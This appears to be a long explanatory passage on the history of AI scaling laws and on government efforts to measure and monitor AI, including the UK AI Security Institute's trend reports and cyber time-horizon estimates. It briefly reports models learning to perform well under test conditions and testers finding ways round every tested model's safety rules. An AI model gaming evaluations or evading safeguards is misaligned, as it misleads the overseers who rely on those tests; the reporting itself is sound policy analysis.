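| Score on BIG-bench | 54.4% | 65.1% |

By this formula, five-sixths of Gopher's reducible loss came from training on too little text. Chinchilla's smaller size raised its loss slightly, but the extra text lowered it by much more. Chinchilla was also cheaper to run than Gopher and did better on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of exam-like questions. It also beat Gopher on 58 of the 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tests.

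The comparison has some weaknesses. Chinchilla was trained with a better method of adjusting parameters than Gopher, which accounts for part of its advantage. Its larger training set was also more likely to contain some test questions, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on the tests where this was a particular concern. They had only two large runs to compare, but a smaller test supported the same conclusion. At 10^21 FLOP, a model of the size they recommended (2.8 billion parameters) outperformed one of the size given by Kaplan's rule (4.7 billion).

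A better split of compute between parameters and training tokens works like an improvement in algorithms. According to the fitted formula, a model with 16 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion training tokens would match Gopher's loss with about a quarter of the compute Gopher used. Anyone forecasting AI progress from compute alone would have missed this gain. A group of 73 human forecasters missed it too. On average, they had predicted that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4 percent, and Chinchilla passed that figure more than a year early.

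The formula becomes much less certain for larger models. For a model with a trillion parameters, the two estimates based on the best models at each budget give 21 and 27 trillion tokens, while the fitted formula gives 94 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a range of only 0.454 to 0.455 for the formula's exponent on compute, which excludes both of their other estimates. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work from a partly reconstructed dataset, disputed that range. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is therefore a rough guide. It is also based only on training compute, and a developer who expects many users may do better to train a smaller model for longer and use less compute on inference.

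### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the discrepancy partly to how Kaplan and colleagues had measured short training runs. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule for shrinking the parameter adjustments in every model, and took the losses for shorter runs from partway through. Halfway through a long schedule the adjustments are still large, so the loss is higher than if the schedule had ended there. This would make training on less data look worse than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues added that many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and that the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

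Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested Hoffmann's explanation by reproducing Kaplan's result on two datasets and changing the method step by step. They traced the gap to three other causes: Kaplan's count omitted the computation in the model's last layer, the warmup period at the start of training was too long for small models, and the training settings needed adjusting for each model size. After correcting all three, they closely matched Hoffmann's result. Contrary to Hoffmann's hypothesis, they found that carefully scheduling the decay of the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, was not essential.

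*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also points to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. It uses Hoffmann's formula to simulate 20 models of the sizes in Kaplan's study. When embeddings are left out of the parameter counts, the simulated results give an exponent close to Kaplan's 0.73. The omission matters most for the smallest models. A single-layer model with 768 parameters outside the embeddings would have about 400,000 in its embedding table, while in a model with 1.5 billion parameters the table adds only about 5 percent. Leaving out embeddings therefore made small models look much smaller than they were, which made the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it did.

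These explanations don't undermine Kaplan's main finding that loss falls smoothly and predictably with scale. The mistake was in how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. No one publicly pointed it out for two years, during which developers spent heavily on models that were too big.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

By 2023 OpenAI was using scaling laws to forecast a model's performance before it finished training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that a run of that size is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so the company needed methods that worked in the same way at small and large scale. It fitted this curve to the final losses of smaller models:

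L(C) = aC^b + c

Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from it, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. It made the prediction by extending a curve fitted to results from smaller models, which had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction was highly accurate.

OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would write short programs, using HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems in the language Python. Here it extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. For each problem it estimated the pass rate, meaning the share of attempts that succeed, and fitted a power law to the average of the logarithms:

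−average(log(pass rate)) = α × C^(−k)

Taking logarithms makes progress visible even on a problem that a small model solves only once in a thousand attempts. If a model never solves a problem, there is no pass rate to extrapolate. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before training ended. The report shows the results for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI wrote that its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, with the main exception that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

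Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's impressive result, an accurate forecast across a 10,000-fold gap in compute. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data, citing competition and safety, and its charts showed compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. It published the forecasts only after the results were known. OpenAI said that predicting capabilities matters for safety and that it planned to register forecasts for more of them before future large training runs. It also acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict.

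### Dates, spending and usefulness

A scaling law relates loss to compute, so predicting when models will reach a given loss also requires a forecast of how quickly compute will grow. A tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by about 11 percent. That increase takes 11 months if compute doubles every 3.4 months, as OpenAI found it did from 2012 to 2017. It takes 20 months at the six-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues estimated, and more than six and a half years if compute doubles every two years. Better algorithms would achieve the same reduction in loss sooner.

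Scaling laws do not predict spending either. Under Kaplan's law, another 11 percent reduction in loss requires ten times the compute, but whether that improvement is worth the money depends on chip prices and what customers will pay. Carey's argument that companies would run out of money applies to any forecast that assumes developers will keep increasing compute.

The link between loss and usefulness is looser still. Kaplan and colleagues said researchers would have to investigate whether lower loss improved performance on language tasks people care about. They compared loss to economic growth, which can be smooth even though no one can foresee the particular technologies behind it. Gopher and Chinchilla show how hard it is to convert loss into task performance, since they differed by about 3 percent in predicted loss but by nearly 8 points on MMLU.

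Developers have also added more stages after *pre-training*, the initial training on large amounts of text. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) argues that developers cannot use existing scaling laws to predict how well a model will perform on a task after these later stages. Models with similar pre-training compute can perform very differently, partly because developers choose different data and use different methods after pre-training.

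### Pre-training and reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026

The laws of 2020 and 2022 remain the starting point for pre-training, and researchers are still refining them. In Hoffmann's formula, limited model size and limited data add to the loss separately, whereas one of Kaplan's formulas allowed them to interact. *Skaling* (2026) combines the two approaches. On one collection of training runs, its errors in extrapolating to larger models were about a third as large as those of Hoffmann's formula, but for the most distant extrapolations they were nearly as large as Hoffmann's. Hoffmann's formula already accounted for 99.5 percent of the variation in those runs, so there was little room for improvement except in extrapolation.

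*Reinforcement learning* is harder to forecast. In this later stage of training, a model attempts problems and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Researchers usually measure the result as a pass rate, which cannot exceed 100 percent. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) finds that an S-shaped curve fits the results more reliably than a power law:

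R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

R0 is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. Planners most want to know the ceiling, but it is hard to estimate before the curve begins to flatten. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), that usually happens only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. A simpler formula, in which the pass rate rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles, fits the earlier part of the curve equally well.

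Both formulas fit the runs in that study almost perfectly, but their forecasts were highly reliable only up to about twice the compute, and only for mathematics and the average across tasks. Coding and planning results varied more. By comparison, OpenAI had extrapolated GPT-4's loss across a factor of 10,000 in compute. A developer planning a large reinforcement-learning run in 2026 would therefore need test runs much closer to full size, which removes much of the saving from testing at small scale.

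Some of the older regularities carry over to reinforcement learning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size and training settings follow power laws in compute, but notes that few researchers have studied the subject. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model's pre-training loss strongly predicts its pass rate after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and that models pre-trained on more text improve faster. Pre-training loss predicted the models' performance after reinforcement learning better than their performance before it.

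## 2019–2021: Why lab researchers treated measurement as policy work

OpenAI's researchers saw their measurements of compute, efficiency and loss as policy work too. In January 2020 Clark told Maguire that he had "an almost naive belief" that policymakers would cope better with AI's effects on jobs if they had better data. By then he had been travelling to Washington every five or six weeks for two years, because he thought American AI policy would affect the whole world.

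He believed, as Hernandez largely did, that numbers would let officials see what was happening in AI, and that people who had the same numbers would agree sooner about where it was heading. Governments could then act early, he reasoned, with milder measures than they would need later.

### Making AI legible

In an interview that Stanford HAI published after the AI Index's workshop on measurement, Clark imagined a car industry that had never standardised horsepower. One company could claim that its engine had 100,000 "foxpower" and another could claim 700,000 "flypower", and nobody could compare the two. AI was a little like that, he said, because developers tested their systems against different standards. He also wanted comparisons to include the resources a system uses, so that people would weigh a useful system that takes enormous amounts of energy against a less useful one that runs on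 a small battery.

The comparison works only if AI has something like horsepower, a quantity that everyone can measure the same way and that describes what the machine can do. Training compute and benchmark scores do not quite fit, because compute is an input and a benchmark score covers one set of tasks.

Clark himself warned against relying on a single score. Suppose a facial recognition system is right 99 percent of the time for most people but only 60 percent of the time for a group that makes up 5 percent of the test. Its overall score is still 97 percent, which hides the failure. Clark therefore wanted many standardised measures, but the more there are, the harder they are for a busy official to read.

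There is reasonable evidence that standard tests can inform officials. Mishra said in the same interview that NIST had uniformly tested competing facial recognition systems for bias and found problems in all of them, although such thorough tests were rare in other fields. Clark described a belief that data could correct. People in Washington kept telling him that the Chinese could only steal inventions, but Elsevier's figures showed the quality of Chinese papers approaching that of American and European ones. He did not say whether the figures had changed anyone's mind.

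### A standard for counting compute

Even training compute had no agreed method of counting, so a company that wanted to report its compute honestly had no standard way to do so. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report whose first author was Miles Brundage of OpenAI, described the difficulties. An 8-bit operation places different demands on hardware than a 64-bit one, but a simple count like OpenAI's treats them alike. A project may also use several kinds of chip. If it starts from an already trained model, researchers must decide whether to count the earlier training.

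The report recommended that at least one AI laboratory account in great detail for the compute used in a single project, and say whether others could adopt the method. This would help researchers compare results and give auditors something to check. If a company had far more computing power than it reported using on the audited project, an auditor could ask what the rest was used for. According to the report, a standard might be practical because a growing share of computing was done in very large data centres run by relatively few organisations.

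*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* proposed only a pilot of detailed compute accounting. It did not recommend requiring this accounting of everyone, because it costs money and the results might be understandable only to experts. The paper also called compute accounting "insufficient on its own" and left open who should see the figures, since companies have commercial secrets and government laboratories have security concerns.

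### Agreeing on where AI is heading

Hernandez hoped that measurements would help people who were talking past each other. He described two camps to Koehler and colleagues. One calls AI the most important technology anyone is working on and has its future uses in mind. The other prefers to discuss what AI can do now and regards forecasting as unscientific. A measured trend is useful to both, because it records what has already happened and anyone can extend it. Hernandez thought most people would accept this more readily than predictions from "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, although he found such predictions persuasive himself.

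Hernandez took Moore's law as his example. He said some people at DARPA had seen how quickly computing was getting cheaper and had correctly worked out what that meant for the future. Someone in the 1960s who knew the trend would continue could have anticipated the internet and smartphones, and invested in basic science that would take 30 or 40 years to pay off. But Moore's law is famous because it lasted, and nobody in the 1960s could be sure it would. Hernandez accepted that a forecaster needs some idea of what would stop a curve. Brockman and Carey had disagreed about what would stop the growth in training compute.

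People can also accept the same numbers and disagree about what they mean. Garfinkel concluded the opposite of what most readers did from OpenAI's compute count, and Brockman and GAO's chief scientist disagreed before Congress without disputing any figures. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that the count had made him expect somewhat faster progress, but that a person's conclusion might depend a good deal on their prior beliefs. So the evidence from OpenAI's best-known measurement mostly counts against the idea that shared numbers produce agreement.

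Hernandez also suggested finding what he called a decision boundary, which requires less agreement. He wanted people to ask how likely an event would have to be before they would act, rather than argue, as they usually do, about how likely it is. If everyone would act on a 1 percent chance, people who estimate 5 percent and people who estimate 20 percent don't need to settle their dispute. OpenAI reasoned similarly in 2018, when it said that the mere possibility of rapid progress justified starting work on safety. Koehler objected that people often can't set the threshold without knowing what the action would cost. A chart of training compute doesn't show that cost.

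### Acting early and lightly

Whittlestone and Clark (2021) made the case for early action most directly in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They argued that better information would let governments intervene sooner and "with a lighter touch than regulation". Without it, they predicted, harmful products would surprise officials and lead to hurried, poorly informed laws.

Lab researchers cited David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which is known for describing a dilemma. People can easily change a technology when it is new, but they don't yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. Measurement seemed to offer some of that knowledge while change was still easy. This reasoning assumes that early measurements are good enough to predict later effects, and that officials who receive a warning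 will choose mild interventions.

One mild policy Hernandez proposed was for governments to give academics large amounts of compute. The compute count showed that academics were falling behind companies, which made it harder for researchers to verify one another's work. "I want academics to have particle accelerators too," he said. Clark (2023), in *Information Markets and AI Development*, argued that governments could steer companies and universities with the same measures AI researchers already used to regulate themselves informally. The history of ImageNet gives this some support, since AlexNet's result on a shared test changed the direction of much of the field without any official instruction.

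There is also some evidence that publishing a measurement can change a company's behaviour. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project showed that commercial face-analysis systems worked less consistently for people of some genders and skin types, and IBM updated its systems in response. But those systems were already on the market, so the case is better evidence for light intervention than for early intervention.

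The same information can also support much stricter regulation. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should track AI capabilities so that they know when to restrain development, and that companies should have to report their capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware. Whether early knowledge leads to light regulation depends on what officials learn and fear. In 2021, the claim that it would was largely unsupported.

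### Why laboratories thought they should do the measuring

Hernandez valued laboratories for their access to experts, and thought that forecasters also need some expertise of their own, because busy experts make time only for people who ask good questions. OpenAI's measurements had already benefited from such access. The designers of other systems had confirmed estimates and supplied figures, and OpenAI had learned from its own training runs how fast chips work in practice.

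OpenAI could also reach an audience. Hernandez said the lab wrote its blog posts for decision-makers of all kinds, including chief executives and politicians, and for researchers deciding whether to read the full paper.

These advantages applied mainly to technical measurements. Researchers at OpenAI could not tell from their work how many people had lost a job to AI. "Right now we're kind of blind," Clark told Maguire. He said that finding out would take detailed censuses of individual industries, and that the United States was only starting to collect such data.

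### When a measure becomes a target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that people who know how others are assessing them try to improve the measure and neglect what it stands for. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a summer 2026 article in Issues in Science and Technology, applies this to AI. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that detected an emissions test and changed the car's behaviour during the test, but an AI model can learn to do well under test conditions without anyone telling it to. Test questions can also end up in the training data, as OpenAI disclosed had happened with GPT-4, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with the questions.

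Strong evidence supports this objection, and Clark himself writes in a chapter heading that benchmarks are becoming irrelevant at an increasing rate. In response, the article proposes using several measures that check one another, employing evaluators with different incentives, and letting each benchmark expire unless someone shows that it still works. This is sensible and close to Clark's warning about single scores, but it worsens the problem of interrupted time series that the 2019 workshop had raised.

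Training compute is less exposed to the problem because every extra operation costs money, so a company has little reason to inflate the total by wasting chip time. It could still choose a convenient way of counting if something important depended on the result, and the unsettled questions about precision and earlier training would make that easy.

### Growth curves and competition

A chart meant to alert governments could also encourage companies to spend more. Hernandez said that the head of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, could show the compute chart to investors as evidence of demand. Scaling laws were even more useful to competitors, who could use them to predict returns from a larger model and decide how to train it. Other developers built larger models over the next two years, although GPT-3's success might have persuaded them to do so even if no formula had been published.

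Clark told Maguire that it made sense to train the largest possible systems, because that scale would be cheap within a few years and whoever had already worked at it would have the best intuition about the future. By this reasoning, a laboratory that wanted to anticipate the growth in compute also had to contribute to it. OpenAI's policy staff knew that the company could do harm. 80,000 Hours recorded *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope* on the day in 2019 when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2, and the interview's listed topics include ways in which OpenAI might make things worse.

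The best defence of publishing is that secrecy might have hurt governments more than rivals. Amodei and Hernandez worked largely from published papers, so a chip company or another laboratory could have drawn much the same chart, while few government departments could have. This argument is convincing for the compute count but less so for the scaling laws, which came from new experiments that few organisations could afford, and it relies on a guess about what competitors would have found out anyway.

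### Companies choosing what to count

In the Stanford HAI interview, Perrault said that people who want more government funding may present figures showing that a country invests too little in AI, while others choose figures showing that it already spends heavily. Laboratories have similar incentives. OpenAI tracked the computing power used in the largest training runs, which grew much faster than that used by some other important systems. This drew attention to an input in which well-funded companies had an advantage. The choice was open and defensible, but an organisation more interested in harm or employment would have started with different measures.

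Clark worked for AI companies throughout, but he and Whittlestone warned that industry could end up assessing its own work if governments stayed out of setting standards. In *Regulatory Markets*, Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argue that relying too much on self-regulation fails to hold AI companies accountable to democratic demands. They propose that governments require companies to buy oversight from private regulators, an idea they first released in December 2019.

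Publishing the calculations is a good partial remedy. Because OpenAI did so in 2018, Carey and Garfinkel could question what the trend meant, and other researchers could later compare it with estimates from a broader set of systems. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* also recommended that governments pay for more academic computing, so that people without a financial interest could test companies' claims about large systems. Neither measure helps when a developer withholds the underlying figures, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's training compute.

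### Officials who cannot or will not act

Better information is of limited use to an official who lacks the authority or the will to act on it. Clark told Maguire that politicians were starting to realise how important AI would be, but that he didn't think anyone was sure what would happen when they wanted to do something about it. Hadfield and Clark write that legislatures and regulators lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into legal requirements. Whittlestone and Clark write that a government might set up a measurement body with no connection to the people making decisions.

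Other fields give some grounds for optimism about measurement. *Building technology to drive AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that better measurement helped drive governance of climate change, food safety and COVID-19 by making problems visible and people accountable. But it also argues that governance improved in all three cases because good behaviour became cheaper, which suggests that measurement is not enough on its own.

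The case for measurement is strongest where a government already has the power to act on the results. Congress could pay for academic computing, as Hernandez wanted, through a kind of spending it already did. But knowing the size of a company's training run would not by itself give any official the right to inspect it.

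## 2021 onwards: The proposal that governments monitor AI, and what they built

In August 2021, Jess Whittlestone, of the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Clark, who had recently co-founded Anthropic, proposed that governments monitor AI. They thought officials could learn a great deal from published research, standard tests and products already on sale, and they did not ask for a right to inspect companies. They thanked Amodei and Hernandez, among others, for discussions and comments on drafts. Within three years the British and American governments had set up bodies to test AI, but both bodies rely on private access to companies' models, which the proposal had ruled out.

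### The information gap

Companies were releasing AI systems into mostly unregulated markets, and governments tended to find out about the effects afterwards. Whittlestone and Clark mention the face-recognition company Clearview AI, faked videos, biased systems, and recommendation systems that could radicalise their users. Officials usually learned about AI by convening experts, which was too irregular and too slow. In other fields they had regular figures, such as those for inflation, traffic on major roads and, during the pandemic, COVID-19 cases.

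Whittlestone and Clark thought governments could close this gap because AI researchers constantly produce measurements and publish most of their work openly, and because the technologies then affecting society had been in development for well over a decade. The two also cited the scaling laws of Hestness, Kaplan and Henighan as a sign that some future progress was predictable. Their argument is persuasive for technical abilities but less so for how those abilities are used. Officials could have learned from benchmarks that face recognition was improving, but not that a particular company would sell it to police forces.

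They define *measurement* as gathering information that should reduce uncertainty about something, and *monitoring* as doing so repeatedly to show changes. A government that monitors several fields can also compare their trends. If it found that AI was improving much faster at attacking computer systems than at defending them, it could put money into defence.

### Face recognition as the model

Their most detailed example is face recognition. The 2018 Gender Shades audit built on a dataset and a method that NIST had developed. In 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems and found that their accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups. It also published 1,200 pages of analysis on the problems of particular systems.

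Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to replace such occasional audits with continuous testing. Companies often update their systems with new data, so a product that passes a test one year may fail it the next. Governments would test commercial systems on existing sets of photographs, so they would not have to collect new pictures of people. Officials could then see which products fell short of a standard, and companies would have a reason to fix them before they attracted bad publicity.

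Face recognition suits this approach unusually well because two photographs either show the same person or they don't, NIST already had the test data, and vendors had products ready to test. For many other concerns, such as how reliably a system works in unfamiliar conditions, no accepted measure existed. Whittlestone and Clark suggested that governments pay for new measures, such as speech recognition tests that use recordings of regional accents. They acknowledged that no set of measures would capture all of AI's effects on society.

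### What governments would track, and why

Governments would also follow research. They could count papers to see which fields were attracting attention, and use benchmarks to see which were advancing. For image recognition, Whittlestone and Clark recommended comparing scores on ImageNet with scores on two harder variants, one made up of natural photographs that are hard for systems to classify and the other of cartoons, sculptures and similar renditions of the same objects. If scores rose on ImageNet alone, the systems would be getting better at the test without becoming more robust.

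Some important fields had few tests of progress for governments to follow. From 2015 to 2017, for example, Amazon ran a yearly contest in which robots picked items from shelves and stowed them. Whittlestone and Clark understood that the company ended it because progress had been slower than it hoped. Robots are expensive to test and physical conditions vary between laboratories, so they thought governments might have to create better tests themselves.

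They listed six uses for the results:

| Use | Example |
|---|---|
| Checking compliance with the law | Retesting a system after its maker updates it |
| Encouraging good products | Ranking systems by fairness, or by energy use |
| Assessing AI's impact | Setting clear standards for the assessments in the EU's proposed AI law |
| Comparing countries | Finding fields in which a country leads or lags |
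| Directing research money | Funding a field that advances quickly but attracts few researchers |
| Early warning | Watching who uses large amounts of compute |

Whittlestone and Clark advised governments to start with small pilot projects, each meeting a need that policymakers had already identified. A government could record cases in which AI had caused harm, count the AI systems used in each sector, or find out which groups were missing from common datasets. It could also track who controlled the supply of talent, data and computing hardware. An existing agency could do some of this work, or a government could create a new department.

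The proposal covered discrimination, jobs, research funding and national security without ranking them. That made it relevant to almost every part of government, but gave a minister with a small budget little help in deciding what to measure first. Whittlestone and Clark said they would talk to policymakers before making more detailed recommendations.

### Watching compute from outside

In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark wrote that governments should not seek more information from a company than an ordinary customer could expect. But they also suggested watching where developers used large amounts of compute, because this could show early who was likely to build very capable systems.

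They justified the interest in compute by saying that, for language models, it was directly related to the potential for benefit and harm, and cited Kaplan's scaling laws. That claim goes further than the laws, which relate compute to loss.

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute only if its developer publishes enough information. Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to work from published papers, as Amodei and Hernandez largely had. But OpenAI withheld the necessary figures when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. A government that relied only on information available to customers could no longer estimate the training compute of one of the world's most important models with any confidence.

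### From public data to company reports

The proposal attracted some early attention, including a VentureBeat article, *An outline for government regulation of AI*, in the week the proposal was published. Clark returned to the idea in his 2023 handbook chapter, calling it "technical observatories". The two British proposals that developed it furthest appeared in summer 2023, after GPT-4's release, and both called for information that companies had not made public.

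*Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) is a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies data and AI. A UK government department supported the work, but the report did not represent the department's views. The report took its definitions of measurement and monitoring from Whittlestone and Clark and repeated their argument about compute. It also went further than their loose reading of Kaplan, stating that OpenAI's researchers had *found* a direct relationship between compute and a model's impact.

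The institute reviewed existing monitoring, including the AI Index, Epoch's database of models and a public database of AI incidents. Some of these projects depended on volunteers or small organisations that might stop, and Epoch could record only what developers disclosed or its staff could infer. The institute therefore suggested that government require companies to report facts such as training compute in a standard form. Cloud-computing providers could make such documentation a condition of service. The institute also proposed that the government ask developers to notify it before they began large training runs. It warned that compute might become a worse guide to capabilities as efficiency improved.

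A few weeks earlier, Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* had set out a voluntary scheme in more detail. They published it through the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, after interviewing policy researchers, British officials and staff at AI laboratories. Developers would send the government a *training run report* at several stages, ideally starting a month before training. The report would give the compute in FLOP, the number, type and location of the chips, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks. A policy manager and two technical experts could run a pilot.

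Three laboratories had just promised the British government early access to their models. Mulani and Whittlestone argued that this access could not replace the reports, because officials would see a model only after it was trained and might lack the skill to run the most demanding tests. They also acknowledged that under their own scheme, secrets could leak to competitors, and companies might run fewer tests if they had to report bad results to the government.

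Whittlestone's focus had shifted in two years from public information to confidential reports, as developers published less. Others wanted governments to compel disclosure. GovAI's *Response to the OSTP Request for Information* told the US government that regulators needed more visibility into advanced AI, and that developers should be required to assess their models' dangers and let outside experts examine the models. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that without such visibility, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. It concedes that benchmarks often miss important abilities, so compulsory reports might still leave officials poorly informed.

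### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government's AI Security Institute has tested advanced models since November 2023. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its expertise is inside government, as Whittlestone and Clark had wanted. *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, calls the institute the best-funded agency of its kind and puts its budget at about £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

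The institute tests models before their release under voluntary agreements with the main developers. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that this access became uncertain in September 2026. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them, and the institute wrote that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked access for all testers outside the US, though ministers never confirmed a general loss of access.

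The AI Security Institute cannot impose rules on developers and says it isn't seeking the power to do so. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers instead to help industry develop standards.

For its first two years it shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. That first public report appeared in December 2025 and drew on tests of more than 30 models. Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* lists the main results:

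| Measure | Earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks | Under 9% (2023) | About 50% |
| Success on software tasks that take a person an hour | Below 5% (2023) | Over 40% |
| Time for testers to find a general way round a model's safety rules | Minutes | Several hours |

The last row compares two generations of models. The institute still found a way around the safety rules of every system it tested. The department said the trends report would appear regularly and was not meant to recommend policies. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says officials will use the report to inform policy and work with developers, but does not name a decision that the results would change.

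The AI Security Institute also measures how quickly abilities spread. It reports on its website that recent open models, which anyone can download and run, match the cybersecurity skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. This measurement is close to the kind of early warning Whittlestone and Clark had in mind, because it indicates roughly how long a government has before an ability is freely available.

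### The American and European bodies

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute at NIST. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the change as a move away from "safety". A column in Mint puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, a small fraction of the British institute's.

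In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before release. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened or disabled safeguards so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. CAISI gets far more access than a customer does, but the announcement included no evaluation results, so the public learned little from it about the pace of progress.

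The body's name may have changed again. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that official documents would call AI "super intelligence", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). NIST's long-standing web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had that title by the end of the month. In October the British institute referred to its American partner as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is probably CAISI.

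The European Union created its AI Office to help implement the AI Act, a law that bases some reporting duties on training compute. The office can therefore rely on legal obligations, while the British and American bodies depend on companies' cooperation. In *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, Howell (2024) reported that the office was already hiring, but doubted that such bodies could know enough. She wrote that regulators usually know less than the companies they regulate, and that AI developers are themselves still discovering what their systems can do. People with the right skills were also scarce, and AI companies wanted to hire them too. Her argument applies to all three bodies, because companies can't report abilities they haven't noticed.

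### Influence and resemblance

The 2021 paper clearly influenced the Ada Lovelace Institute, which cites it for definitions and several arguments. Whittlestone's part in the GovAI proposal is another direct link. The government bodies' work resembles what the paper proposed, but there is no comparable evidence that the paper influenced it. NIST was testing face recognition before the paper appeared, and Whittlestone and Clark used it as their model, so in that case the government influenced the paper.

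The British institute employs its own experts, repeats its tests and publishes trends, all of which the paper recommended. But it concentrates on the security risks of the most advanced models and relies on privileged access to them, while Whittlestone and Clark gave at least as much attention to bias and other harms in products already on sale. The institute is closer to the GovAI proposal, although the laboratories had promised access before that proposal was published. The launch of ChatGPT and the release of GPT-4 would have given ministers strong reasons to create such a body even without the 2021 paper.

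### How Britain estimates the pace of cyber capabilities

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains one of its trend estimates in detail. The institute has a set of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. It rates each task by the time a human expert would need to complete it. Experts were timed on a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

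The institute then runs each model on all the tasks and calculates its *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model would succeed 80 percent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. The institute fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date to estimate how long the time horizon takes to double.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year the difference is considerable:

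2^(12/8) = 2.8

2^(12/4.7) = 5.9

An official relying on the November estimate would have expected models to manage tasks nearly three times as long after a year, while one relying on the February estimate would have expected almost six times as long.

Even the faster rate soon looked too slow. At one doubling every 4.7 months, getting from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 4.9 doublings, or 23 months. Counting from Anthropic's release of Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, that put the eight-hour mark in August 2027. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was completing all six of the institute's tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, on every attempt. The institute could not tell whether this was a single jump or a new trend.

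The institute acknowledges several weaknesses in the estimate. There were only six long tasks, and experts had timed few of them. The institute also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. This understates what the models can do, but without the limit they succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated. Still, leaving out any one model from before Mythos Preview changes the doubling time only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

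Other researchers have found similar rates. The British institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from data published by METR, an American non-profit that estimates time horizons for software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, which tested cybersecurity skills with the help of ten professionals, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. All three estimates put the doubling time at a matter of months, but they use much the same method and could share its faults.

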